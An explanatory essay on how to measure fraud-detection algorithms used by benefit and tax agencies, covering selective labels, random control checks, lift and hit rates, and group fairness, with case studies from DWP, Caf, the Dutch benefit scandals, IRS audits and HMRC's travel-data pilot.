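An operator that checks everyone it flags can count how many are innocent and so calculate its hit rate, the share who are guilty. But it doesn't learn whether the people it left unchecked are guilty, a problem called selective labels, so it can't tell how much fraud it missed or whether its alerts do better than random selection. This problem tends to get worse the longer the system runs.

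### Learning from the cases the system picked

Suppose a benefit agency has 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. A gang using shared bank accounts made 500 of the fraudulent claims, and the other 1,500 come from claimants with undeclared partners. The agency's system is good at spotting shared accounts but useless at spotting undeclared partners. It flags 1,000 claims, and staff find 400 frauds among them, all by the gang.

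The 40 percent hit rate is correct. But the system caught 400 of the 2,000 frauds, and the agency's records contain only those 400, so if the agency tests the system against its records, the system will appear to have caught every fraud. Anyone who reads the records will also conclude that benefit fraud is mostly about bank accounts.

The agency then retrains the model on its own results. It has 400 claims it knows to be fraudulent, 600 it has cleared and 99,000 it never checked. If it treats the unchecked claims as honest, it gives the model 1,500 examples of undeclared partners labelled "honest". If it leaves them out, the model has no examples of undeclared partners to learn from. In both cases the new version will rely more on shared bank accounts. If it flags 1,000 claims the next year and 450 are fraudulent, the hit rate will have risen to 45 percent, which looks like progress, but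 more than three quarters of the fraud will still get through. If the gang then stops using shared accounts, the hits will collapse, and a manager could easily conclude that fraud is falling.

Real agencies know a little more than this, because tip-offs and data from other bodies bring in some cases the model didn't choose. But those cases are biased in their own way, since neighbours report only what they can see.

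### Checking people at random

The remedy is a random control group, which the operator must draw from everyone it scored and check exactly as it checks the flagged cases. Staff may go easier on a case if they know it was picked at random, which is one reason to hide the score from them.

How many cases does it need? Suppose the agency checks 1,000 random claims and finds 20 frauds. Its best estimate of the base rate is 2 percent, but another 1,000 claims would have given a slightly different answer. The usual margin of error, which is wide enough to cover the truth in about 95 samples out of 100, is

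1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the share of frauds in the sample and *n* is the number of checks. Here it comes to 0.9 percentage points, so the base rate is probably somewhere between 1.1 and 2.9 percent. (The formula is slightly off when there are so few frauds, and a more exact one gives 1.3 to 3.1, but it is good enough for planning.) Halving the margin takes four times as many checks. An agency that finds no fraud at all in 1,000 random checks can't conclude that there is none, because the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent.

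Even a rough base rate lets you estimate the share of fraud a system catches and the share of honest claims it flags. Say the agency has a million claims and flags 50,000 of them, and 6 percent of the flagged claims, or 3,000, are fraudulent. With a base rate of 2 percent there are 20,000 fraudulent claims in total, so the system catches 15 percent of them. It also flags 47,000 of the 980,000 honest claims, a false positive rate of 4.8 percent. The base rate's margin of error carries through, so the share of fraud caught could be anything from about 10 to 27 percent. The lift is 3 (6 percent divided by 2 percent), and multiplying it by the share of claims flagged always gives the share of fraud caught, here 3 × 5 percent = 15 percent. An outsider can use this to check the results an operator reports.

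The lift has a margin of error, which is usually wider than people expect. If 1,000 flagged claims contain 60 frauds and 1,000 random ones contain 20, the lift is 3, but the data are consistent with a lift anywhere from about 1.8 to 4.9. Most of the uncertainty comes from the random group, because it has so few frauds. To know the lift to within about 20 percent, an operator needs around 100 frauds in the random group, which means 5,000 checks at a base rate of 2 percent and 100,000 at 0.1 percent, so random checks are not much help with very rare offences.

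Nearly everyone in a control group is innocent. A random claim has a 2 percent chance of being fraudulent, below the 5 percent needed to justify even asking a question under the made-up costs used earlier. Random checks therefore have to be justified by the information they provide. The added burden is fairly small, because 1,000 random checks would add 980 innocent people to the 47,000 whom this system already flags.

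The IRS has audited random tax returns, on and off, since the 1960s. Its first programme made taxpayers justify their returns line by line, and the IRS dropped it in the 1990s amid budget pressure and complaints about the burden. The replacement, the National Research Program, started with returns for 2001 and is less of a burden because auditors don't have to ask taxpayers about entries that the IRS can confirm from its own records. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to update the formula that picks returns for ordinary audits, so the formula is based on data from returns that nobody suspected.

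Even a random audit can easily miss cash income that left no record, so the IRS scales up what its auditors find. The size of that adjustment depends on a statistical model, so the final figure is partly an estimate even though the sample is random.

### The British model for benefit advances

*UC Advances Model*, a DWP fairness assessment from July 2025, explains how DWP uses the control group among its advances referrals to measure the model's lift. DWP combines random samples of requests the model rated high risk and low risk, in equal proportions. It then compares the share of high-risk requests that staff found fraudulent with the share in the combined sample. DWP reports that the model was 2.9 times as effective as random selection from the combined sample in 2024-25.

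It is hard to see how DWP got that number from that method. If half of the combined sample is high-risk requests, the sample's fraud rate must be at least half the high-risk rate, so the lift can't go above 2. Presumably DWP weighted the two halves to match their real proportions, which would be correct, but the assessment doesn't mention it. Weighting can make a large difference. If the model flags 5 percent of requests, and 6 percent of those and 1.8 percent of the rest are fraudulent, the lift is about 1.5 without weights and about 3 with them.

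Even if the lift of 3 is correct, the share of flagged people who are innocent depends on the base rate. If 2 percent of requests are fraudulent, a lift of 3 means a hit rate of 6 percent, so 94 percent of the alerts are false. If 20 percent are fraudulent, the hit rate is 60 percent and 40 percent of the alerts are false. Lift also has a ceiling, since a hit rate can't exceed 100 percent. The highest possible lift is 5 at a base rate of 20 percent and 50 at a base rate of 2 percent, so a lift of 3 is decent in the first case and weak in the second.

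*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from the department's most senior civil servant, reports that staff rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, with a direct saving of less than £5.0 million. This is consistent with the earlier estimate of £4.4 million. From these numbers and a lift of 3, we can roughly estimate how many innocent people the model must have flagged, assuming that every rejection was right.

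| Base rate | Hit rate | False share of alerts | Innocent people flagged in three years | Saving per innocent person flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 94% | 110,000 | £40 |
| 5% | 15% | 85% | 40,000 | £110 |
| 7.5% | 22.5% | 78% | 24,000 | £180 |
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 4,700 | £940 |

DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances cost between nothing and £60 million in 2024-25, or at most 7.5 percent of the £0.8 billion paid. If fraudulent requests are about the same size as honest ones, the base rate of fraud is probably no higher than that, which would make roughly four in five of the alerts false, or more. The estimate leaves out fraud that DWP stopped before paying, so the rate among incoming requests could be somewhat higher, though 20 percent seems very unlikely.

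DWP must have both hit rates, since it needed them to calculate a lift of 2.9, but it tends to quote only the ratio, as in a 2025 answer to MPs on Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* page. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and what proportion DWP had upheld. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department answered that it doesn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and listed its other anti-fraud work. This may be literally true, since the advances model sends requests to an employee for review and not to an investigator, but it doesn't include the figures he asked for. Newer figures may be in DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which discusses an assessment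 of the model's effectiveness.

Schofield also told MPs that the department has no formal random enquiry programme for advances and so can't give precise statistics on how many are fraudulent. That is odd, because the department has a control group. Perhaps the group is large enough to monitor the model but too small for official statistics. Even then, MPs would learn more from a rough base rate with a margin of error than from the lift.

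Whether the model is worth having is a separate question. DWP can't say what it costs, because it can't separate that from its other spending on data analytics. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, says the small savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. Schofield replied to MPs that the department's controls as a whole have prevented far more fraud indirectly. As evidence, he cited estimates that advances fraud fell from between £20 million and £85 million in 2021-22 to between nothing and £60 million in 2024-25. Those ranges overlap, and DWP changed several controls over the period, so the fall can't show what the model contributed. As for the harm, delaying an honest person's payment by a day to save £40 is not obviously wrong, although a flagged person may also have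 to find extra documents.

An older DWP system has the opposite gap, because its hit rate is public but its lift is not. It picked out housing benefit claims that might be fraudulent or mistaken. In June 2024 the Guardian reported that two-thirds of the claims the system had flagged as high risk over three years were legitimate, and that DWP had wrongly investigated more than 200,000 people. AI Incident Database's *Incident 738*, which collects the press coverage, adds that the system had done better in a pilot. A system that is right one time in three could be very good or useless, depending on how many claims are wrong overall. If 10 percent of all housing benefit claims were wrong, its lift was more than 3. If a third were wrong, picking claims at random would have worked just as well.

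### The French model, trained on a random sample

France's family-benefits fund, Caf, uses random checks both to build its model and to test it. Its local offices pay 13.8 million households a month, and every year they check 6,000 files that the fund picks at random. According to Caf's technical note *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the model introduced in January 2026 was trained on two years of these checks, or 12,000 files. It looks for households that were overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. Of the randomly picked files, 18 percent had such an overpayment.

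Training on a random sample avoids the selective labels problem because the files are not chosen on suspicion. It works here because large overpayments are common, so the 12,000 files contain about 2,200 examples to learn from. If Caf had been looking for something that affects 2 percent of households, it would have had about 240, which isn't many for a model with 17 variables. Agencies looking for rarer things may have to learn partly from past investigations.

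After training, Caf freezes the model for several years to avoid the feedback loop in the example above. DWP, by contrast, feeds the outcomes of reviews back into its advances model to make it more effective, according to the National Audit Office. Its problem is less severe than the imaginary agency's, since some of those reviews presumably come from the control group. But a frozen model can become outdated. Caf built its previous model on data from October 2015 to March 2017 and was still using it at the end of 2025, after two of the main benefits had been reformed and Caf had started filling in income declarations automatically. It would probably be best to retrain often but only on new random files, and Caf already collects 6,000 of those a year.

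Even that wouldn't keep a model fully up to date. The random files from 2022 and 2023 predate automatic declarations. Those declarations should remove many of the mistakes the model is meant to detect. So Caf built two versions, one for the period before the change and one that estimates its effect, and combines them according to how much of the past two years each covers. Caf will stop using the older version in March 2027.

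The technical note explains how Caf will measure the new model's performance, but the results are not yet available. Caf plans to track the share of checked files with a large, long-lasting overpayment, the share with any overpayment, and the typical amounts. It will also calculate these figures for two simpler methods, which are choosing files at random and choosing the households that received the most in benefits over six months.

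More operators should compare their models with a simple rule, because beating random selection isn't hard. In Caf's random sample, 42 percent of the households that received more than €250 a month of in-work benefit had a large, long overpayment, compared with 18 percent overall. An official who used only that fact to select households would get a lift of 2.3. The most that any model could achieve at this base rate is about 5.6. If the new model's lift is 2.5, it will hardly have been worth building, since the simple rule does almost as well.

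In France, inspectors add another layer of selection. They choose files using other information as well as the scores, and they plan home visits to limit travel. The results of the checks will therefore reflect the inspectors' choices as well as the model's scores. Caf says it will monitor how many high-scoring files remain unchecked after several months, which should show how far the inspectors' choices differ from the model's ranking.

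### What counts as a correct alert

The old French model picked 166,000 checks in 2024, and Caf classed 7 percent of them as fraud. That is lower than the 18 percent from the random files, but it doesn't show that the model did worse than random selection, because the two figures count different things. The 18 percent counts any large, long overpayment, whatever the reason, while the 7 percent counts only cases where Caf decided, after a formal procedure, that the household had acted intentionally. Caf says that nearly all its checks are meant to find mistakes, and that some happen to find fraud.

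The old model chose only about 6 percent of the checks that Caf's staff carried out, but those checks accounted for 26 percent of all the fraud that Caf detected that year. Some of the difference must come from how staff did the checks rather than from whom the model picked. A third of the model's checks were home visits, which are more thorough, compared with fewer than 4 percent of staff checks overall.

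The false share of the French alerts was 93 percent if a correct alert means a household that committed fraud, and certainly lower if it means a household that received the wrong amount. Both are reasonable things to measure, and the choice should depend on what the operator does next. If the operator only corrects the payment, an alert about a household that made an honest mistake is correct. If the operator imposes a penalty or notes on the file that somebody is a suspected cheat, the same alert is a false positive.

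DWP divides overpayments into three types. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), a case counts as fraud if the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information, or didn't report a change, and there is "a suspicion of fraudulent intent". Without that suspicion it is claimant error, and if the authorities made the mistake, it is official error. The estimates for 2025-26 are £6.8 billion of fraud, £2.0 billion of claimant error and £1.1 billion of official error. Nearly a third of the overpaid money went to people whom DWP's reviewers didn't suspect of fraud.

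The auditors also dispute some of the labels. When a claimant doesn't properly declare income from another benefit, DWP sometimes counts this as the claimant's error, even though its own records show that the person receives that benefit. The head of the National Audit Office has argued since 2018-19 that these are official errors. The sum is small, at £62 million in 2025-26 for the benefits DWP measured. But a model trained on such labels would learn to flag people for something the department already knew, and each alert would count as a success.

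A more serious problem is how DWP judges whether the model was right to flag a request for an advance. If an employee refuses the flagged request, the fairness assessment treats the referral as correct. But a refusal doesn't prove that the person did anything wrong. Some of those 7,000 people may have been honest but unable to find the right document in time.

Counting refusals as frauds can make a system look better or worse than it is. Suppose there are 60 frauds among 1,000 flagged requests and 20 among 1,000 random ones, so the true lift is 3. If staff refuse 80 percent of the frauds and mistakenly refuse 5 percent of the honest requests, they refuse 95 flagged requests and 65 random ones. The apparent hit rate is then 9.5 percent instead of 6, which overstates the system's accuracy, but the apparent lift is only about 1.5, which understates its usefulness. Now suppose staff find the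 same things suspicious as the model does, and wrongly refuse 10 percent of honest people in the flagged group but 2 percent in the random one. The apparent hit rate rises to 14 percent and the apparent lift to 4. Without knowing how often staff wrongly refuse people in each group, nobody can tell whether DWP's 2.9 is too high or too low. Hiding the score from staff doesn't rule out the second possibility, because they are looking at the same claim as the model.

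DWP could estimate how many of the claimants it refused were honest by reviewing a few hundred refusals with better evidence. It already does something similar for its annual statistics. For 2024-25 it drew about 12,900 benefit claims at random, and reviewers contacted the claimants and asked for evidence such as tenancy agreements and bank details. If a review like that found that 1 in 10 of the refused claimants were honest, DWP could correct its hit rate and estimate how many people it had wrongly turned down. It would also have to review a sample of approvals to find the frauds that staff missed.

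Even when an operator has both a targeted group and a random one, comparing them can mislead if they define errors differently. The 20 and 24 percent mentioned earlier for DWP's reviews of existing Universal Credit claims would give a lift of about 0.8, which would suggest that the rules that choose most of the cases do worse than chance. DWP reasonably objects that the random exercise counts even tiny errors. The Canary (2026) reports DWP's more recent finding that 21 in 100 Universal Credit claims were overpaid in 2025-26, but this doesn't settle the question because it leaves out underpayments and covers a different year.

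DWP could get around this by comparing the targeted cases with randomly chosen ones. According to the National Audit Office, it already picks some cases in the review programme at random, to check for new kinds of error. The same staff review these cases under the same rules, so the comparison would give a proper lift. If the lift were close to 1, DWP could stop targeting. The programme, which cost around £358 million over three years, might still pay for itself, because a fifth of all claims are wrong and even a random check has a good chance of finding an error.

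## Finding out which groups the false alarms fall on

A system's overall hit rate is an average over everyone it flags. If 85 percent of an agency's alerts are false, the false alerts could be spread evenly across claimants or fall mostly on foreigners or single mothers. To find out, an auditor needs each group's hit rate and its *flag rate*, the share of the group that the system flags. People often argue from the flag rate alone, which can mislead them in either direction.

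Say an agency scores 10,000 people in each of two groups, A and B. It flags 300 people in A, and 60 of them turn out to be cheats, a hit rate of 20 percent. It flags 600 people in B, and whether that looks unfair depends on how many of them turn out to be cheats.

| Hit rate in B | Cheats caught in B (60 in A) | Honest people flagged in B (240 in A) | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 540 | The score overstates the risk in B |
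| 20% | 120 | 480 | B has more fraud, or the system catches more of it |
| 30% | 180 | 420 | The score understates the risk in B |

Surprisingly, the system in the last row flags B twice as often as A but probably still flags too few people in B, because the agency would catch more cheats if it moved some of its checks from A to B. In the top row, the system flags 300 more honest people in B than in A but catches no more cheats there.

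An honest person in B is more likely to get a false alarm in every row, even where the hit rates match. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of cheats caught, *f* for the false positive rate and *h* for the hit rate,

*f* = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *h*) / *h* × *d*.

If *h* and *d* are the same in both groups, *f* has to be higher in the group with more fraud. In the middle row, if 2 percent of A and 4 percent of B are cheating, the system catches 30 percent of the cheats in each group but flags 2.4 percent of the honest people in A and 5 percent in B. Chouldechova (2017) derived this in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, a paper about scores that predict reoffending. So when base rates differ, an operator usually can't make all three rates equal across groups. Equal hit rates mean that the operator requires equally good grounds before bothering anybody, which seems a sensible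 aim for a light check. Unequal false alarms should count for more when a check does more harm to innocent people.

### Unequal hit rates under one threshold

Comparing hit rates has a weakness that statisticians call *infra-marginality*. A hit rate is an average, so it reveals little about how the operator treats borderline cases.

Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated and an agency checks everyone with at least a 20 percent chance of cheating. In group A, 100 people are over the threshold, each with a 25 percent chance. In group B, 100 people are also over it, but 50 have a 25 percent chance and 50 have a 75 percent chance. The agency finds 25 cheats in A and 50 in B. An auditor who saw only those hit rates would conclude that the agency required less evidence to check people in A, although it used the same threshold for both groups.

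The same weakness can hide real bias. Suppose instead that A has 50 people at 30 percent and 50 at 70 percent, and the agency checks them all. B has 100 people at 30 percent and 100 at 50 percent, and the agency checks only those at 50. The hit rate is 50 percent in both groups, yet the agency checks people at 30 percent in A and not in B.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found that comparing hit rates could give misleading results in practice. They built a test that estimates the threshold and the spread of risk together, and ran it on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. They had to infer the thresholds because police officers don't write them down. An agency with a model has everyone's score, so it can take people with the same score and check whether the same share of them are guilty in each group.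 It may not have enough cases to do this, though, since a small group may have only a handful of people near the threshold.

A cruder check uses only the hit rates. If the score is calibrated for every group and the agency flags people who score 20 percent or higher, no group's true hit rate can be below 20 percent, however risk is distributed within it. If a group's hit rate is well below that, the score overstates its risk.

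### What DWP found in its advances model

DWP published both measures for its Universal Credit advances model in July 2025, using requests from the previous financial year. For each characteristic, DWP divided the other groups' rates by the largest group's rate, so a ratio of 2 means a rate twice as high as the largest group's. A refused advance again counts as a correct flag.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that the flag was right | DWP's reading |
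|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
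| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

The worst figure is for people over 66. It implies that the model flags them 49 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but they made only 0.1 percent of the requests, and DWP asks readers to treat the figure with caution. They are on Universal Credit only because of a partner or a transfer from the old tax credits, so their claims look unusual. If the ratio is right, the model flags at most about 2 percent of the younger group, because it can't flag more than 100 percent of the older one.

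The 55 to 65 group is a bigger worry because it is less odd. If flags on people aged 35 to 44 are right 15 percent of the time, flags on people aged 55 to 65 are right about 9 percent of the time, and the model raises about three times as many false alarms per request for the older group. Infra-marginality could explain some of this, if many older claimants score just above the threshold. DWP could check by comparing people from the two groups who have the same score, but it didn't publish that comparison.

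DWP calls a result good when the two measures move in the same direction, meaning a group gets more flags and they are right more often, or fewer flags and they are right less often. This test is too lenient. Couples get slightly fewer flags than single claimants, but the flags are right only about a quarter as often. If 15 percent of flags on single claimants were right, staff would review about 7 single claimants for each fraud they found, but about 28 couples. That suggests the model should flag couples much less than it does, yet DWP counts the result as good. The figures for people who reported an illness have the same problem.

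DWP describes its result for non-UK nationals inconsistently. In one place it says their flags were as likely to be right as those on UK nationals, and in another it lists them among the groups whose flags were less likely to be right. The first description is closer to the data, because the ratio of 0.97 was not statistically different from 1. Equal hit rates rule out the crudest kind of unfairness, where the extra flags find no fraud, but they leave two possible explanations for those flags. Fraud may be about twice as common in requests that claim to come from non-UK nationals, or the model may flag those requests more readily and so catch a larger share of an ordinary amount of fraud. DWP's control group includes low-scoring requests, so it could help distinguish between these explanations if it contains enough frauds.

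DWP fairly points out that fraudsters lie about who they are, so a false claim may imitate an honest group without anyone in that group having done anything wrong. This matters for deciding who is to blame, but honest non-UK nationals still get more than twice as many false alarms.

Staff may also wrongly refuse honest people more often in some groups than in others. Suppose they check 1,000 flagged requests from UK nationals and correctly refuse 200. Among 1,000 from non-UK nationals, they correctly refuse all 110 frauds but also refuse a tenth of the honest people, perhaps because foreign documents take longer to get. That makes 199 refusals. Both groups appear to have a hit rate of about 20 percent, but the real rate for non-UK nationals is 11 percent.

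DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination, based on the employee's blind review, the right to ask again, the one-day median delay and the lift of about 3. It also promised to retrain the model and repeat the analysis. These are decent reasons to keep running a light check, but they mostly concern how much a flag burdens people, not who gets flagged. The one-day median combines everyone and leaves out honest people whom staff refused.

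Of the nine characteristics protected by the Equality Act 2010, DWP tested only age. It asks claimants optional questions about the others, but uses the answers only when at least 70 percent of people respond, and too few of the flagged claimants had. The response rate may never reach 70 percent, since people committing fraud have little reason to fill in an equality survey. DWP also says that nationality isn't a protected characteristic, although the Act protects race and defines it to include nationality.

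Big Brother Watch describes the disparities as bias and treats nationality, couple status and illness as proxies for ethnicity, marital status and disability. It wants DWP to halt any tool with a disparity it can't explain. DWP replies that none of the three can stand in for a protected characteristic. DWP is right that a gap between nationalities doesn't measure a gap between ethnic groups, but a gap of 2.27 is a strong reason to collect the ethnicity data. Whether to halt the model is harder to judge, because DWP would have to replace it with other checks and the assessment has no comparable figures for those.

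### Three Dutch systems

A similar case in the Netherlands came earlier and did much more harm. The Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit and sent the riskiest to an employee. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the employee got no explanation of the score. Until October 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million. The authority didn't need to compare hit rates, because nationality was an input to the model.

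The model caused only part of the damage. Officials also pursued whole groups of parents on suspicion and reclaimed entire years of benefit over small errors, which ruined many families. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state has been compensating parents since.

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model between 2017 and 2021 to rank about 30,000 people on welfare each year for investigation. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, working with the magazine WIRED, obtained the model and published *Inside the Suspicion Machine* in 2023. The model used 315 variables and was trained on about 12,700 past investigations. The reporters fed it made-up claimants, changing one detail at a time, and found that being a woman, being young, having children and struggling with Dutch each raised the score. This showed how the model treated people, but the reporters would have needed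 the results of random checks to learn whether the extra suspicion was justified. The city had stopped using the model before the article came out, after its own audit office warned in 2021 that variables such as language could produce biased results. Amsterdam later built a model with bias checks from the start and dropped it after a pilot.

The student-grant case is the most useful for operators who think they have avoided the problem, because the system was so simple. From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch education agency, DUO, checked whether students who received the higher grant for living away from home really did. It chose whom to visit partly with a risk profile based on course type, age and distance to the parents' address. Young students on vocational courses who lived near their parents scored highest. The profile did not include origin, but students with a migration background are more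 likely to fit that description. In 2023 journalists asked lawyers about the students they represented, and almost all of those students were from migrant families.

An outside investigation found indirect discrimination, meaning a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The education minister apologised in March 2024, and that November the government set aside about €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

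The case also produced a way of looking for bias without data on protected traits. Holstege, Jorgensen, Padh and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, analysed data on more than 250,000 students. Their tool groups people with similar characteristics into clusters and picks out those that the system treats unusually badly. It highlighted the disparity between students of Dutch origin and those with a non-European migration background, which the researchers already knew about from other figures. A person still has to interpret the clusters, so the tool could help DWP decide where to look but couldn't show that its model is unbiased. DWP might also ask the statistics office to link the flags to census answers and return only totals, which would let it compare ethnic groups without holding data on any individual's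 ethnicity.

### What the French fund left out

France's family-benefits fund (Caf) removed nationality from its new model at the outset, even though the variable might well have improved its predictions, since the rules for foreign claimants differ and can cause overpayments. For other sensitive variables, Caf asked whether benefit law explains a link with overpayments. It removed the claimant's sex, because nothing in the rules depends on it, and also removed the address. It kept the presence of a child over 19, because children's age and earnings affect entitlement. It was willing to keep disability benefits on the same grounds, but they did not improve the predictions enough to stay in.

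It also dropped behavioural data, such as logins to its website (an older version had counted the days on which a claimant went online), and records of earlier checks and disputes. The one exception is a variable for people who repeatedly lower their pre-filled income by an average of more than €150 a month without anyone having verified the change. This variable multiplies the odds of an overpayment by 2.9.

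The model still uses income and benefits, and they matter a good deal. Other things being equal, a household that gets more than €250 a month of in-work benefit has 2.7 times the odds of a large, long overpayment as one that gets none, which would raise an 11 percent risk to about 25 percent. Caf says this is unavoidable because the benefits most prone to error depend on income. It adds that the model picks fewer households with no income than random selection would, since people with nothing to declare make fewer mistakes.

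Leaving out variables didn't make the groups equal. According to CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), minutes from the ethics committee of the fund's national office, 31 percent of single parents have a long overpayment, compared with 18 percent of all households. Single parents account for 27 percent of large, long overpayments, but they made up 49 percent of the top 1 percent of scores under the old model and make up 40 to 43 percent of the top 5 percent under the new one.

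*Mémoire en réplique*, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's brief for organisations suing the fund, draws on an internal study of all claimants in 2024. Single parents made up 16 percent of households but 49 percent of the old model's checks. They were about five times as likely to be checked as other households, for roughly twice the risk. Households of one foreign adult made up 8 percent of the total but 23 percent of the checks. The brief says that nearly all the gaps persist in the new model.

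Some of the excess occurs whenever an operator checks only the very top of a ranking, because a group with somewhat higher average risk can have far more than its share of the extreme scores. The ethics committee's working group expected single parents to be about half of those checked if the fund checked 1 percent of households, or 138,000, and 40 to 43 percent if it checked 690,000. Checking five times as many households would therefore make the proportions more even, but it may not be better for single parents, since more of them would be checked.

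The working group found no direct discrimination against single parents, partly because 98 percent of them fall into a category of the employment variable that has an odds ratio of 1, meaning no added risk. But that category is only the baseline that Caf measures the others against, and couples who both work get 0.8. A single parent therefore scores higher than a similar two-earner couple.

In October 2025 the Défenseure des droits, France's public rights ombudsman, sent the court her opinion. La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital-rights group leading the case, says she confirmed the discrimination. As the brief quotes her, she concluded only that the fund had not shown that there was no indirect discrimination, or that checking protected groups more was necessary and appropriate. In this area of law, once claimants present facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to justify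 the practice. Her finding that the fund failed to do so is serious, but it does not prove that the model discriminates.

The two sides mostly disagree about what would count as a justification. The fund told the court that its targeting falls more on low-income households "par construction" (by design). Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2026), in *Mémoire en observations*, answers that this design is itself the discrimination. He had already argued that the state can't make benefit rules complicated and then use poor people's mistakes as its excuse. The argument about complexity has some moral force, but accepting it in full would rule out almost any targeting of errors in means-tested benefits.

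Hit rates for each group, meaning the share of checks that find an overpayment, would narrow the dispute. Caf's plan for monitoring the new model covers how often it leads to checks on each group, but lists hit rates only for the model as a whole. Caf could compare the risk the model predicts for single parents with their actual risk, because one year's 6,000 random files should include about 960 single parents, roughly 300 of them with a long overpayment.

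### Race in American tax audits

What the system looks for can matter as much as the variables it uses. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith, Hertz and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2023) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The IRS doesn't record race, so it could not have used race directly to select whom to audit.

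The researchers studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year. They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their name and neighbourhood, and tested the estimates on North Carolina voters, who state their race when they register. Because the estimates are uncertain, the researchers calculated the racial gap in audit rates in two ways, one likely to understate it and one likely to overstate it, and so reported a range.

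Much of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low earners. The IRS audited Black claimants far more often than other claimants. To see whether this was because they underreported more tax, the researchers used the IRS's random audits to build their own models for selecting audits. A model designed to find the most underreported tax did not select Black taxpayers at higher rates. The audit rate for Black taxpayers rose when a model was designed to minimise the share of audits that found nothing, or to find only wrongly claimed credits.

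Suppose one tax return has a 60 percent chance of a $2,000 mistake in a credit, and another has a 40 percent chance of hiding $10,000 of tax on business income. An agency that wants a high hit rate audits the first, while one that wants the most money audits the second. The second audit is more complicated and costs more, but its expected sum is $4,000 instead of $1,200. If Black taxpayers file more returns of the first kind, aiming for a high hit rate produces a racial gap in audits even if the agency uses no data on race. A hit rate can therefore be high, and even equal across groups, because the agency has gone after the mistakes that are easiest to confirm.

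In May 2023 IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may be audited at higher rates than their share of the population would suggest. That September, about eight years after people filed the returns in the study, he said the agency would substantially cut audits by letter that focus on the credit.

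## Piloting, changing and stopping the system

An operator that first pilots a system, trying it on a limited number of people, can find problems much sooner than the IRS did. But the results apply only to the system tested in the pilot. In 2024 HMRC, the British tax authority, piloted one way of checking Child Benefit claims, and in 2025 it rolled out a different one.

### Checking claims against travel records

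HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad generally lose it, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between the first claim and the child's sixteenth birthday, so payments can continue for years after the family leaves. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find these families using data from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Airlines send the Home Office passengers' details before they fly, so the data include people who cancelled or missed their flights. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data alone couldn't establish where somebody lived.

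For the pilot, which ran from March to December 2024, HMRC gave the Home Office the details of 200,000 claimants chosen at random. The Home Office sent back 4,262 who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then searched payroll records for signs that these people still had jobs in Britain, and cleared 527 people, or 12 percent of the matches. Other quick checks removed 79 more. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, suspended their payments immediately and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 2,245 of them ineligible.

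HMRC puts the pilot's hit rate at 61 percent, dividing the 2,245 hits by the 3,656 people whose payments it suspended. The auditors put it at 54 percent because they also count the 527 people whom the payroll check cleared, which raises the total to 4,183. Both figures are correct, but the 54 percent is more relevant to a decision about dropping the payroll check, because without the check the people it clears would have their payments suspended too.

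Either figure may overstate how many claimants had left. HMRC ended payments to anyone who didn't reply, so a person who never opened the letter counts as ineligible. *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, from the Belfast investigative news site The Detail, reports that about 14 percent of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal. The auditors' count seems to allow for those appeals, but it can't allow for people who never appealed.

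HMRC considered the pilot a clear success. Its other Child Benefit enquiries found fraud or error about half the time. HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments, and that a full programme would save about £14 for every £1 spent. The government usually expects at least £3.

### What changed before the rollout

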